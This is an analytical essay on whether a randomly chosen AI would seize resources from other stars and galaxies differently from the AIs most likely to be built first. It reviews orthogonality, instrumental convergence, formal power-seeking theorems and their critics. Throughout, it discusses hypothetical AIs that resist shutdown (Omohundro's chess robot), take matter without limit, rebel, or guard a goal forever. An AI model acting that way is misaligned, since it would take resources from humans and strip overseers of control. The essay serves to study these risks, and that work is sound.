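# Would a randomly selected AI mind use distant resources differently from the easiest AI to build?

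## What is being compared, and why does the difference matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day be able to use matter and energy beyond Earth, including the asteroids, most of the Sun's output, other stars and in principle other galaxies. Writers on the dangers of advanced AI often predict that almost any sufficiently capable AI would take as much of these distant resources as it could reach. They base this prediction on reasoning about possible AIs in general. But particular methods, data and commercial pressures shape the AIs that people build, so the prediction may not hold for them.

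In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagined an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. Suppose that goal had been drawn at random from all possible goals. Suppose also that a second AI learned to predict human writing from a vast amount of text, and that a company then funded further training so it could draft contracts and repair software for paying customers. If both became far more capable than any human, would they use the resources around other stars in the same way?

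A random AI, such as the sand-counter, is an imagined AI whose final goals, those it pursues for their own sake, are drawn at random from all possible goals under some stated rule. A first-built AI, such as the contract-drafter, is the kind of highly capable AI that is easiest to produce with the methods, data and incentives developers have, and so is likely to come first. An AI of either kind is expansionist if it would take distant resources without limit whenever it could.

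The difference matters even to people who never leave Earth, because an AI with a use for every star also has a use for Earth's matter and sunlight, and a reason to remove anyone who might get in its way. If the first powerful AIs don't seek resources on that scale, humans may still be around to decide who gets the rest of the solar system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the allocation of newly valuable resources beyond Earth among the challenges of advanced AI.

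### Goals and what serves them

Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* explains final goals by contrasting them with money. People want money for what it buys, so money is an instrumental goal, something an agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal.

The argument depends mostly on two theses about these goals. The first, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that roughly any level of intelligence could go with roughly any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal. *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any achievable goal, there is a possible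 agent that has it. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special twist or defect. If a person who was paid enough could work out how to make huge numbers of paperclips, an AI that simply wants paperclips could work it out at least as well.

Neither form is a forecast of what anyone will build. Stuart Armstrong defends a version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but he points out that the first AIs will come from a specific team using specific methods, probably aiming for a narrow range of possible goals. For designers, the thesis is therefore mainly a warning that an AI will not have good goals just because it is intelligent.

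Some philosophers reject orthogonality. Müller and Cannon, as Dung describes their objection, argue that humans can ask whether their own goals are reasonable and morally defensible, which suggests that a superintelligence could too. If a strong version of this objection were right, comparing the two kinds of AI would lose most of its interest, since both would reason their way towards the same goals whatever goals they started with. Bostrom answers that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty moral insight requires, or could have other desires strong enough to override that insight. His answer seems sufficient here, because planning is the part of intelligence that machines need to reach other stars.

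Orthogonality on its own makes a random AI look unpredictable. The second thesis, instrumental convergence, makes it somewhat more predictable, because agents with very different final goals share certain instrumental goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) called these shared goals "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) told a conference that such a robot would resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal and the robot has no built-in concern for anyone hurt in the process.

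Omohundro later summarized each drive in a single line in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). His line on resources is that if your goal is to play good chess and more resources would help you play better, you should try to get more. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how often more resources would help with the goals an AI might really have, and how hard the AI would work for a small improvement.

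Bostrom's definition is more guarded. Some instrumental values are convergent, he writes, in the sense that attaining them raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. (A few lines earlier he has "almost any" agent doing so. "Many" is a good deal weaker, and readers of the argument often slide from one to the other.)

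Bostrom then applies the idea to distant resources. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve nearly any purpose, including faster computers, backup copies and defences. They also become much easier to obtain once someone can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself from whatever material it finds, because one successful launch can start the settlement of a large part of the universe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of very little use to the AI. He argues that even an AI whose goals concern only its home planet might have reason to gather outside matter for planning and protection. He expects the usual result to be a sphere of machinery expanding at some fraction of the speed of light. He also names cases where the reasoning fails, such as when rivals of similar power have already taken what is within reach.

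This argument doesn't depend on where the AI's goal came from, so it can apply to a randomly selected AI. Bostrom also describes predicting a superintelligence's behavior from the goals its designers successfully gave it, or from the motives it inherited if it began as a copy of a human mind. Both methods require facts about how the AI came to exist. Some of these facts will be available for the first AI built, and they may show that a prediction that was reasonable without any of them is wrong.

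### How cheap the stars might be

Much depends on the claim that expansion would take very few resources. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates what it would take, using designs that nobody can build yet but that known physics seems to allow. In the paper's scheme, automated machines take Mercury apart and turn half of its mass into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the work speeds up, and on the paper's assumptions it takes about 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers then fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram self-copying machine and a rocket to slow it down on arrival.

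| Braking rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch energy (joules) | Time for the collectors to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours |
| Matter–antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours |

These totals include spares in case of collisions with dust, with two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest. Speed matters because the universe is expanding, which is carrying the most distant galaxies permanently out of reach. If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tons, the upper limit the two researchers considered, the launches would need about 900 to 11,400 years of collected sunlight, which is still a very short time on a cosmic scale.

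At half the speed of light, a probe would reach the nearest star in under nine years and cross the Milky Way in roughly 200,000. Reaching other galaxies would take millions or billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that only about 263,000 galaxies are close enough that a probe launched from them at that speed a billion years ago could have reached us by now. "Distant resources" therefore covers things that an AI might value very differently, from a planet it could mine within decades to galaxies it could not use until long after the Sun has died.

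Armstrong and Sandberg regard their figures for dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest part of the design. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assumed, getting beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would become problematic. But the Milky Way alone has about 250 billion stars, so Bostrom's point about the effort of acquiring resources doesn't depend on reaching remote galaxies. His point makes the details of an AI's goals more important, because when extra matter takes almost no effort to get, an AI with only a slight use for it has reason to collect it, and an equally slight aversion to taking it might be enough to stop it.

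### Random under which rule?

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, described a space of all possible minds. Humanity occupies a tiny dot in it, and "AI" refers to nearly everything outside the dot. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible designs, and as *Orthogonality Thesis* points out, any claim that no mind has some property has that many chances to be false. Yudkowsky warned against generalising over the whole space.

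Instrumental convergence looks like that sort of generalisation. It escapes the objection by covering most goals and allowing exceptions, but "most" has no meaning for an infinite set of goals until someone says how to weight them. Arbital's *Random utility function* gives one way to do this. It represents each goal as a computer program that scores outcomes, and gives the goal U a probability in proportion to 2^(−K(U)), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. This heavily favours simple goals, since a goal that takes ten more bits to write down is about a thousand times less likely. Arbital suggests possible corrections, such as keeping the simplest goals from getting nearly all the probability, or leaving out goals that no physical system could pursue.

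Other selection rules give different random AIs. One could assign every distinguishable outcome its own random score between 0 and 1, but Arbital sets this aside because no agent could feasibly optimise such a patternless goal. One could pick from the agents that really exist somewhere in the universe, but the result would then depend on how minds come to exist. Or one could draw whole minds instead of goals. *Against Instrumental Convergence* takes this last approach and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Omohundro's: most minds do nothing even remotely useful, and one picked at random from a useful subset would probably do the bare minimum that the selection required. Such an AI leaves the stars alone because it lacks competence. The usual argument therefore has to fix the AI's competence in advance and randomise only its goals, and the mathematical theorems about random goals also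 need a rule for drawing them.

### Easiest in what sense?

"Easiest to build" is also ambiguous. It could mean easiest to specify, but two of the main defenders of orthogonality differ on which goals are easiest. Bostrom thinks it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi than one with human-like values. Armstrong expects human goals to be the easiest to try to implement, because people understand them best. Both can be right, since people can understand a goal without being able to write it in code. If "easiest" means shortest to code, the contrast between the first-built AI and Arbital's random one nearly disappears, because the goals that are easiest to write are also the most likely to be drawn.

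Developers of present-day systems, however, do not write goals down in that way. They choose data and a method of scoring behaviour, and an automatic process adjusts the system until it scores well. The easiest AI to build by training has whatever goals, if any, this process tends to produce. Those goals may not be simple, or what the developers had in mind. According to *Orthogonality Thesis*, the researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals could remain stable in powerful systems, perhaps because trainers can properly supervise only goals about the system's own sense data. An AI with such goals would care about its score, and about contracts only as a way to get it.

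Money also affects which AIs get built. An AI that counts sand might be easy to make, but nobody will pay for the computers it needs. Investors and customers select for systems that do useful work, which often involves pursuing goals over long periods. It is unclear how far that pushes towards expansion. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a later essay for AI Impacts, the researcher Katja Grace warns that "goal-directedness" is a vague idea, and that the kind favoured by economic pressure or training may not imply a zealous drive to control the universe.

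Of these three, training and money describe how companies build AIs now, so they are the better guide to which kind of AI will be built first. Ease of specification would matter more if someone found a way to write a goal directly into a capable system.

### How the question arose

Grace had raised the underlying doubt in late 2014, while running an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In her notes on orthogonality, *Superintelligence 9*, she granted that any level of intelligence might in principle go with any goal, then asked which kinds of general intelligence are plausible. In the comments, one reader doubted that humans could predict a superintelligence's goals. Another agreed about an arbitrary superintelligence but thought the goals of one "that we actually build" were much more likely to be predictable. The first reader replied that "that we actually build"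 no longer describes a system once it has rewritten itself into something far smarter.

The next week's notes covered instrumental convergence. Grace knew of no strong criticism of the thesis, so she played devil's advocate. She argued that predicting an AI's priorities requires knowing its alternatives. For example, becoming more intelligent looks useful for almost anything, yet adult humans spend little effort on it. Nobody had said how strong the convergent goals were, or how to weight the space of possible values. The argument also assumed default rational agents in normal circumstances, which might be nothing like the agents and circumstances that engineering produces. Even if almost every conceivable set of values favoured ruthless acquisition, it would not be very surprising if an AI made imperfectly from human values disliked greed, or cared about acquiring things only by certain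 means. Her questions for further research included whether nearly all final goals would make an AI want to expand beyond the cosmological horizon, and which instrumental goals converge among just the AIs that people are likely to develop.

The first-built AI could be less expansionist than the random one, equally expansionist, or more so. It may be less expansionist because it picked up human scruples while learning human language, or because paid work taught it to finish a job and stop. The two may be equally expansionist if nearly every open-ended goal gives a reason to gather resources, since it would then hardly matter whether the goal was drawn at random or came from training. The first-built AI may be more expansionist because a random draw can land on goals that call for no action at all, whereas developers discard systems that do nothing and pay for ones that persist. Some of the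 people such an AI might serve would also want distant resources for their own ends. Armstrong and Sandberg mention space enthusiasts, certain religious groups and utilitarians hoping to spread value across the universe.

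## What would a randomly selected AI do with distant resources?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that most capable AIs would gather resources. Since 2016, several researchers have tried to prove parts of this claim in mathematical models. Most of the proofs are short, and their assumptions deserve more attention than the algebra, because if one assumption fails for a random AI, that AI may have no use for other stars.

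### Regions an AI does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into a finite number of regions, each with its own state. At every time step, the AI picks an action for each region. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the AI sends there, and an action can use up resources or produce more. The AI's utility measures how well the state of the universe at the end matches its final goals, and is the sum of a separate utility for each region. The AI always follows a plan that gives the highest total.

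Suppose the AI is indifferent to one region, so every state of that region is worth the same to it. Whether the AI leaves the region alone depends on whether the region offers what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan that may need some resources to start but uses up none permanently, and that produces new resources at some point. Their example is building solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. If the new resources would let the AI do better in the other regions than it could without outside supplies, every optimal plan takes resources from the region it doesn't care about.

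Another theorem covers an AI that cares a little about the region. Suppose the condition of a distant planetary system can change an AI's score by at most 2 points, and the AI can score 10 points elsewhere without using the system's matter. If using that matter would raise its score elsewhere to 13, every optimal plan mines the system, because the AI gains 3 points and loses at most 2. If the matter would raise the score elsewhere only to 11, the theorem doesn't apply, and the AI may leave the system as it is.

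Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The AI wants as many 1s as possible, and values them more in some regions than in others. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which ruins the bit permanently, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. In a region where it places no value on 1s, it burns every bit, or all but one, provided the other regions started with enough 0s to be worth flipping. In a region where it does value 1s, it leaves at most one 0, and every other bit ends up as a 1 or is burned for energy.

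The model easily accommodates space travel. The AI's actions have no effect in a distant region until it obtains and spends the resources needed to get there, so the journey is an investment that may or may not return more than it uses. Plentiful resources in one region give the AI no reason to skip another that would still yield a net gain. A rich asteroid belt, for example, wouldn't stop it from going on to the next star. This is also a reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, who suggested that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would simply leave humanity alone.

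All of this assumes that more resources would make a better result possible. The theorems don't show that this is true of most goals, and they don't involve drawing goals at random. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their AI is unrealistically good at finding the best plan and is outside the universe it acts on. A simplification that matters more for distant resources is that only the final state counts. The AI therefore loses nothing by waiting, and matter that becomes useful after two billion years is as good as matter it can use tomorrow.

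### Counting goals by shuffling them

Working out what most goals would favour requires a way to count goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) offers one that doesn't require choosing a single probability distribution over goals. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite set of states. The agent's actions determine the probability of reaching each next state, and a reward function assigns every state a number. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and at 1 they count as much as immediate ones.

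They define the power of a state s as the average, over a range of reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V\*(s, γ) is the highest total of discounted rewards the agent can expect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward that the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

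To define "most", Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, counting each distinct result once. If the options at one state include a relabelled copy of the options at a second, then at least as many shuffles give the first state more power than the second as give it less. Under some further conditions on the layout, at least as many shuffles make it optimal to head for the larger set of options as for the smaller one. A broader theorem shows that agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time tend to end up in larger sets of possible end states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possible endings. Most ways of assigning rewards to the endings therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately.

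These theorems are about options and don't mention matter or energy. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also note that some shuffles may be more likely in practice than others, and that trained systems are rarely optimal.

Even power in their sense is sometimes not worth seeking. In one of their examples, an agent can choose between routes to two positions, with powers of 3/4 and 2/3. From the more powerful position it can reach three end states, including both of those reachable from the weaker one, but it takes longer to reach those two. With independent random rewards, the route to greater power is best only a third of the time. Similarly, an industry spanning the solar system might be useful for goals in general but only delay a particular AI in achieving its own.

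### Tarsney's random agent

The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the most careful definition of a random AI. In Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the agent chooses whatever gives the highest expected utility, meaning the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by how probable they are. Its utilities come from a random draw that meets three conditions:

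- **Symmetric:** swapping utilities between outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals, so the draw favours no outcome in advance.
- **Regular:** the draw rules out no range of possible utilities.
- **Almost surely non-uniform:** the chance that the agent values every outcome equally is zero, since such an agent would have no goals.

Tarsney measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and some extra ones. A random agent is then more likely to choose the situation with more lotteries, but it might not, because the extra ones may be of no use to it.

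Interiority is a stronger relation, in which the better situation extends the range of lotteries in every direction. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and with Earth's resources an AI can make any one of them 60% likely and the others 20% each. With the resources of the whole solar system, it can make any one 80% likely and the others 10% each. Whichever outcome it prefers, the larger range contains a better lottery, so it seeks the solar system's resources with probability 1. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad result to get them. The proof assumes only that the agent prefers some outcome to another. It doesn't use symmetry or regularity, so it would also hold under the rule that makes simpler goals more likely.

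It is hard to show that resources extend the range in every direction. Tarsney admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization", because it assumes that money, energy or computing power helps with any goal. That assumption can fail. For example, taking Mercury apart for solar collectors would give an AI far more energy, but it would rule out every future in which Mercury still exists. An AI that wanted above all to keep Mercury intact would gain nothing from this. Most real choices rule something out, so real options rarely stand in either of these relations.

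Tarsney tries looser measures of power, which can rank one range of lotteries above another after the outcomes are relabelled. These measures rank more pairs of options, but he proves that no measure can rank every pair and still predict what random agents will do. For example, an AI might have one of two kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. A shield lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A booster lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each.

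An AI that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the shield, which guarantees it a good result, to the booster, which gives it about a 92% chance of one. An AI that is happy with only one outcome prefers the booster, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. Tarsney's three conditions allow a draw to produce almost entirely easily pleased AIs or almost entirely AIs that want a single outcome. Without knowing more about the draw, we can't say which option a random agent would probably take. The same uncertainty applies to distant resources, which an easily pleased AI might want mainly for defence.

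An AI's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No agent can do better by its own standards than having absolute power, and coming close is almost as attractive. In a world of many comparable powers, where seeking more power is risky and means giving up other good things, we can predict much less from the theorems. An AI with no rivals and with probes that require as few resources as Armstrong and Sandberg's would be much closer to the first situation. Even then, Tarsney notes, it may not seek more power if its prospects are already very good.

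### How many outcomes are out there?

Tarsney leaves it to others to calculate how likely a random agent is to choose more power, since the answer requires an exact rule for drawing utilities. In a toy case, an AI can stay home, which leads to one outcome, or go out and then pick any of nine others. If each of the ten outcomes gets an independent random score between 0 and 1, each is equally likely to score highest. Nine of the ten are outside, so going out is best 90% of the time.

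If the nine outcomes differ only in something the AI doesn't care about, such as which of nine identical stars it uses, they share a single score. The AI is then comparing two random numbers, and going out is best only half the time.

| How the outcomes divide | Chance that going out is best |
|---|---|
| One at home, nine outside | 90% |
| One at home, nine outside that count as one | 50% |
| Nine at home, nine outside | 50% |
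| Nine at home, nine outside that count as one | 10% |
| One at home, nine outside, with luck choosing among the nine | 50% |
| One at home, nine outside, with the trip costing 0.1 | 80% |

The first four rows could all describe the same stars and the same home. Physics can't determine which row is right, because two outcomes should count separately only if the AI's goal distinguishes them, and nobody knows that goal.

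A randomly selected AI looks almost certain to go out for distant resources if we divide outcomes as finely as possible. Suppose every distinguishable arrangement of matter gets its own random score, and going out lets the AI control just ten switches with two settings each. The switches have 1,024 possible combinations, and staying home leaves them in their current one. The AI would therefore have to go out to get the highest-scoring arrangement in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Any star system offers far more than ten switches, so the share would be even higher.

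But Arbital sets this rule aside as infeasible. A rule that favours simple goals gives a less obvious answer, because a simple goal can leave out nearly everything. An AI that wants one switch on Earth to stay on would care about other galaxies only where they affect that switch, while an AI that wants as many switches on as possible would care about every galaxy. The theorems don't show how much of the probability goes to each kind of goal.

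### Whether the journey is part of the outcome

Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, also draws goals at random in *Instrumental Divergence* but is much less worried by the result. Gallow gives a score to every way the world might turn out. The scores are independent and spread symmetrically around the same average. In a one-off choice between any two acts, a random AI is equally likely to prefer either. This matches the row of the table where luck chooses among the nine outcomes, because having more possible results doesn't help an AI that can't select among them.

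Gallow does find three biases. One is that the AI leans towards acts that leave less to chance when it has several acts to choose from and its scores for outcomes follow a bell curve. The expected utility of an act with uncertain results is an average of many scores, so it tends to be middling, while an act with a sure result is more often the best or the worst.

The AI also tends to keep its present desires. If it keeps them, it can later choose whichever of two prizes it now prefers, but if it changes them, it will end up with a particular one. Keeping them gives it the better of two random scores instead of a single score, so it is the better choice about two times in three.

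Finally, a randomly selected AI tends to keep its choices open. Gallow imagines a game that offers a different prize each day and ends as soon as the AI takes one. A random AI will very probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is worth taking only if it beats all the later ones. This supports the 90% figure in the toy case, where going out corresponds to waiting.

He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which are survival, self-improvement, better technology and resources. A preference for having later choices is also not the same as a preference for staying alive. Suppose an AI can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if it survives. A random AI will tend to play, because most of its possible plans begin with pulling the trigger.

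The biases could also conflict over distant resources. Launching self-copying probes might create many later choices, but sending them out of contact for thousands of years leaves a great deal to chance.

Gallow and Tarsney differ partly over what an outcome includes. In many of the formal models, an outcome doesn't include how the AI reached it. An AI in these models can always ignore extra resources, so having them can't make it worse off. Gallow thinks that in real decisions, outcomes should include what the agent did. Calculating pi all day is then a different outcome from calculating pi after a break to mine asteroids, and an AI could prefer never to have taken the break. On this view, no outcome available to an AI that stays home is also available to one that has left to gather resources, so the inclusion result no longer applies.

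Tarsney considers agents with preferences about their own actions and grants that we couldn't be certain what such agents would choose in any particular case. But he argues that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so random agents might still seek power more often than not. That seems right when an agent's preferences about the journey are weak compared with its preferences about what lies at the end. When they are strong, the case for expansion depends mostly on how many further choices the journey opens up, so it again rests on counting options.

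Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about the agent's goals. An AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail by its own standards if it stopped to gather anything. Even the few hours of sunlight in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would be a long delay for it.

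A related worry is that the theorems are trivial. Gallow remarks that if power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, of course it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that agents will make sacrifices for power, since an agent that would gain in every direction will accept some risk to get it.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued without limit

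David Thorstad doubts that any of this supports fears of catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he divides the usual claim into three. The first is that some things would help agents with a wide range of goals. The second goes further, saying that many agents would pursue those things. The third goes much further, saying that they would pursue them to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He would find money useful and works for his pay, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

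For distant resources, the three claims would be that other stars are useful to most agents, that most agents would try to use some of them, and that most would take all they could reach. Tarsney's interiority result supports the second claim when its condition holds, but how much an agent would take depends on how long additional resources keep improving its options. The comparison with bank robbery is less reassuring for a random AI than for a person. Thorstad has scruples about robbery because it would violate his other values. A randomly selected AI might be averse to using other stars, but nothing about random selection makes that likely.

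He also objects directly to how Turner and colleagues count. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state in the model with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an AI can move around in but never leave. Each state might stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the AI could do elsewhere, so by the theorem at least as many shuffles favour entering it as favour staying out.

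If defenders of the theorem accept this conclusion, then offering every AI a Dreamland is an easy remedy for power-seeking. If they say instead that an intelligent AI would see that the states are all much alike, they can no longer use the fact that shutdown is only one state among many to argue that the AI would avoid it. Both answers depend on how the modeller divides up the possibilities, as in the toy case.

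For distant resources there may be a way out. Engineers would have to build Dreamland from matter on Earth, and a machine on Earth has far fewer distinguishable states than a galaxy. Anyone who counts finely enough to make Dreamland tempting should count the stars just as finely, and the stars then offer much more. But this helps only someone who accepts the fine counting in the first place, and for goals that an AI could actually pursue, that is doubtful. (Thorstad's separate complaint, that a shuffled version of an AI's values may not be one it could easily have had, concerns real AIs more than random ones.)

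Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, which is what it means to promote a goal. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The obvious account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires something to compare the action with. If the comparison is with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even when a job applicant is sure to be hired as long as they don't pester anyone. Sharadin concludes that, on this account, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative.

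Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but this gives little reason to worry, because an AI will rarely have only those two options. It would be more alarming if extreme amounts also promoted almost any goal better than moderate amounts, but for many goals they don't. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin also examines a different account of promotion, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better, and argues that this account doesn't support the alarming claim either.

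Sharadin argues that nobody has given a reason to think most of the goals a superintelligence might have require extreme amounts of resources, and that anyone who claims to know nothing about an AI's goals can't rely on that premise. This is a good objection to the general thesis. It is less decisive once someone specifies a rule for drawing goals, because the rule determines how common each sort of goal is. For example, if every arrangement of matter gets its own score, nearly all goals have some use for extreme amounts of resources.

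The gum example also depends on the purchase being immediate. If the aim were to keep anyone from ever taking the gum away, more resources might slightly raise the chance of success for as long as the universe lasts, and on the probability account any increase counts as promotion.

### From the nearest planets to the last galaxy

If a randomly selected AI cares only about results, and distant resources would improve its options in every respect, it will want them whatever its goals are and will give up something to get them. This prediction is much weaker than the claim that almost any random AI is expansionist. The stronger claim holds for goals that score every arrangement of matter separately. It remains unproved for simpler goals, although Gallow's bias towards open choices gives it some support when controlling more matter brings more decisions.

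The case that a randomly selected AI would use resources is stronger for nearby resources than for distant ones. The asteroids and the Sun's output could help with many projects within decades and multiply what an AI can do on Earth. Distant galaxies would provide nothing for millions or billions of years. Such delays don't matter in the models, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares count only the final state, and Turner and colleagues' broadest theorem is about agents that give the far future as much weight as the present. An AI that cared more about early results could use Mercury's resources, as predicted, but leave Andromeda's unused.

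Distant resources may also add fewer new options than nearby ones. The first large supply of energy beyond Earth might allow kinds of project that were impossible before, but the billionth galaxy mostly allows more of the same kinds. Extra galaxies matter to an AI that wants as many paperclips or digits of pi as possible, but much less to one that wants to make or protect a single thing, unless it keeps using resources to become slightly more certain that it has succeeded.

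## Which goals would leave distant resources unused?

Some random draws will produce an AI whose goal looks small, such as getting one sandwich or keeping one lamp lit. Such an AI might still use resources from other stars, but five features could lead it to leave them unused. Its goal may need only a limited amount of resources, concern only one place, or end at a deadline. The AI may care much less about later results than about early ones. Distant resources may also take more effort to obtain than they are worth to it. Some researchers see possible safety measures among these features. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommends studying "domestic" goals, which are limited in scope, and how large discount rates affect the way AIs acquire resources.

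### Satiable goals and extra certainty

A satiable goal is one that an AI can fully meet with limited resources. In an online debate about whether almost any advanced AI would capture all the energy it could, one reader gave the example of wanting a sandwich that evening. No plan that involved harnessing the Sun would have worked better than going to a sandwich shop.

Armstrong replied that an AI that wanted to be absolutely certain of its sandwich would still have a use for the universe's resources. The sandwich might not be genuine, somebody might steal it, or it might go bad and need replacing. More resources would reduce these risks only very slightly, but that is enough if the AI gives up nothing it cares about. Bostrom describes an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips and keeps testing them after making them, gathering more resources for each round of tests. He adds the condition that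 no other action offers the AI higher expected utility.

That condition can easily fail, because expeditions carry risks. Suppose the AI has already succeeded with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε. If an expedition has a probability δ of ruining the goal, the AI's chance of success after launching it is at most 1 − δ, so launching can be worthwhile only if δ is smaller than ε. For example, if there is a one in a million chance that the sandwich is fake, and a one in a hundred thousand chance that launching probes would frighten people into destroying the AI and its sandwich, the AI should not launch them.

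Checking at home also makes ε smaller. If each test independently has a one in a thousand chance of missing a fault, passing ten tests reduces a doubt of one in a million to one in 10³⁶. The AI would do the easy tests first, so it would have very little doubt left by the time it considered other stars. Some doubts can't be removed by any number of tests, such as the possibility that its memory is false, so using distant resources for more testing wouldn't remove them either.

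So an AI that seeks certainty would expand only if expansion were extremely safe. It might be that safe for an AI with no rivals left. Both probabilities would then be tiny, and nobody knows which would be smaller.

Armstrong's reply works better for things that need guarding than for things that need checking. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. It could use spare energy to make extra sure of the colour and to build defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue. Painting the car takes an afternoon, but the AI would have to guard it forever, because every century brings new threats that earlier tests did nothing to remove.

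One way to avoid this is to make the AI a satisficer, an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong describes one that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine expected paperclips. It stops when it is 90% sure it has made ten, because 90% of ten is nine. A maximiser whose utility has an upper limit might go on counting its paperclips over and over.

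But a satisficer has no reason to prefer a modest plan to an enormous one if both reach the target. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that it would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is still ten. Armstrong also doubts that a satisficer would remain one, as do Yudkowsky and Soares in "Can we just make it lazy?", from *If Anyone Builds It*.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes an AI that always prefers more resources but soon gets very little from them. Its utility from wealth *w*, measured in dollars, is

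u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The number α sets how quickly the benefit of extra wealth falls. At α = 0.01, the AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the whole universe. If it already had $1,000 safely, gaining the universe would raise its utility by only about 0.005% of the maximum. With $10,000, the gain would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the maximum, so the AI would refuse any expedition if the chance of losing everything was greater than that.

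This goal isn't strictly satiable, but it gives the AI less reason to expand than many satiable goals do. It has the same weakness as the sandwich example. Forethought acknowledges that an AI almost certain to win a rebellion would still rebel. For the same reason, an almost perfectly safe expedition would attract it.

A satiable AI may still use distant resources if it can't get what it needs on Earth. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such an AI to a hungry person. Hunger is easy to satisfy and compatible with being a good person, but most people would steal if they had no other way to eat. Similarly, if people cut off the AI's electricity on Earth, it might go into space for sunlight, though it would stop once it had enough.

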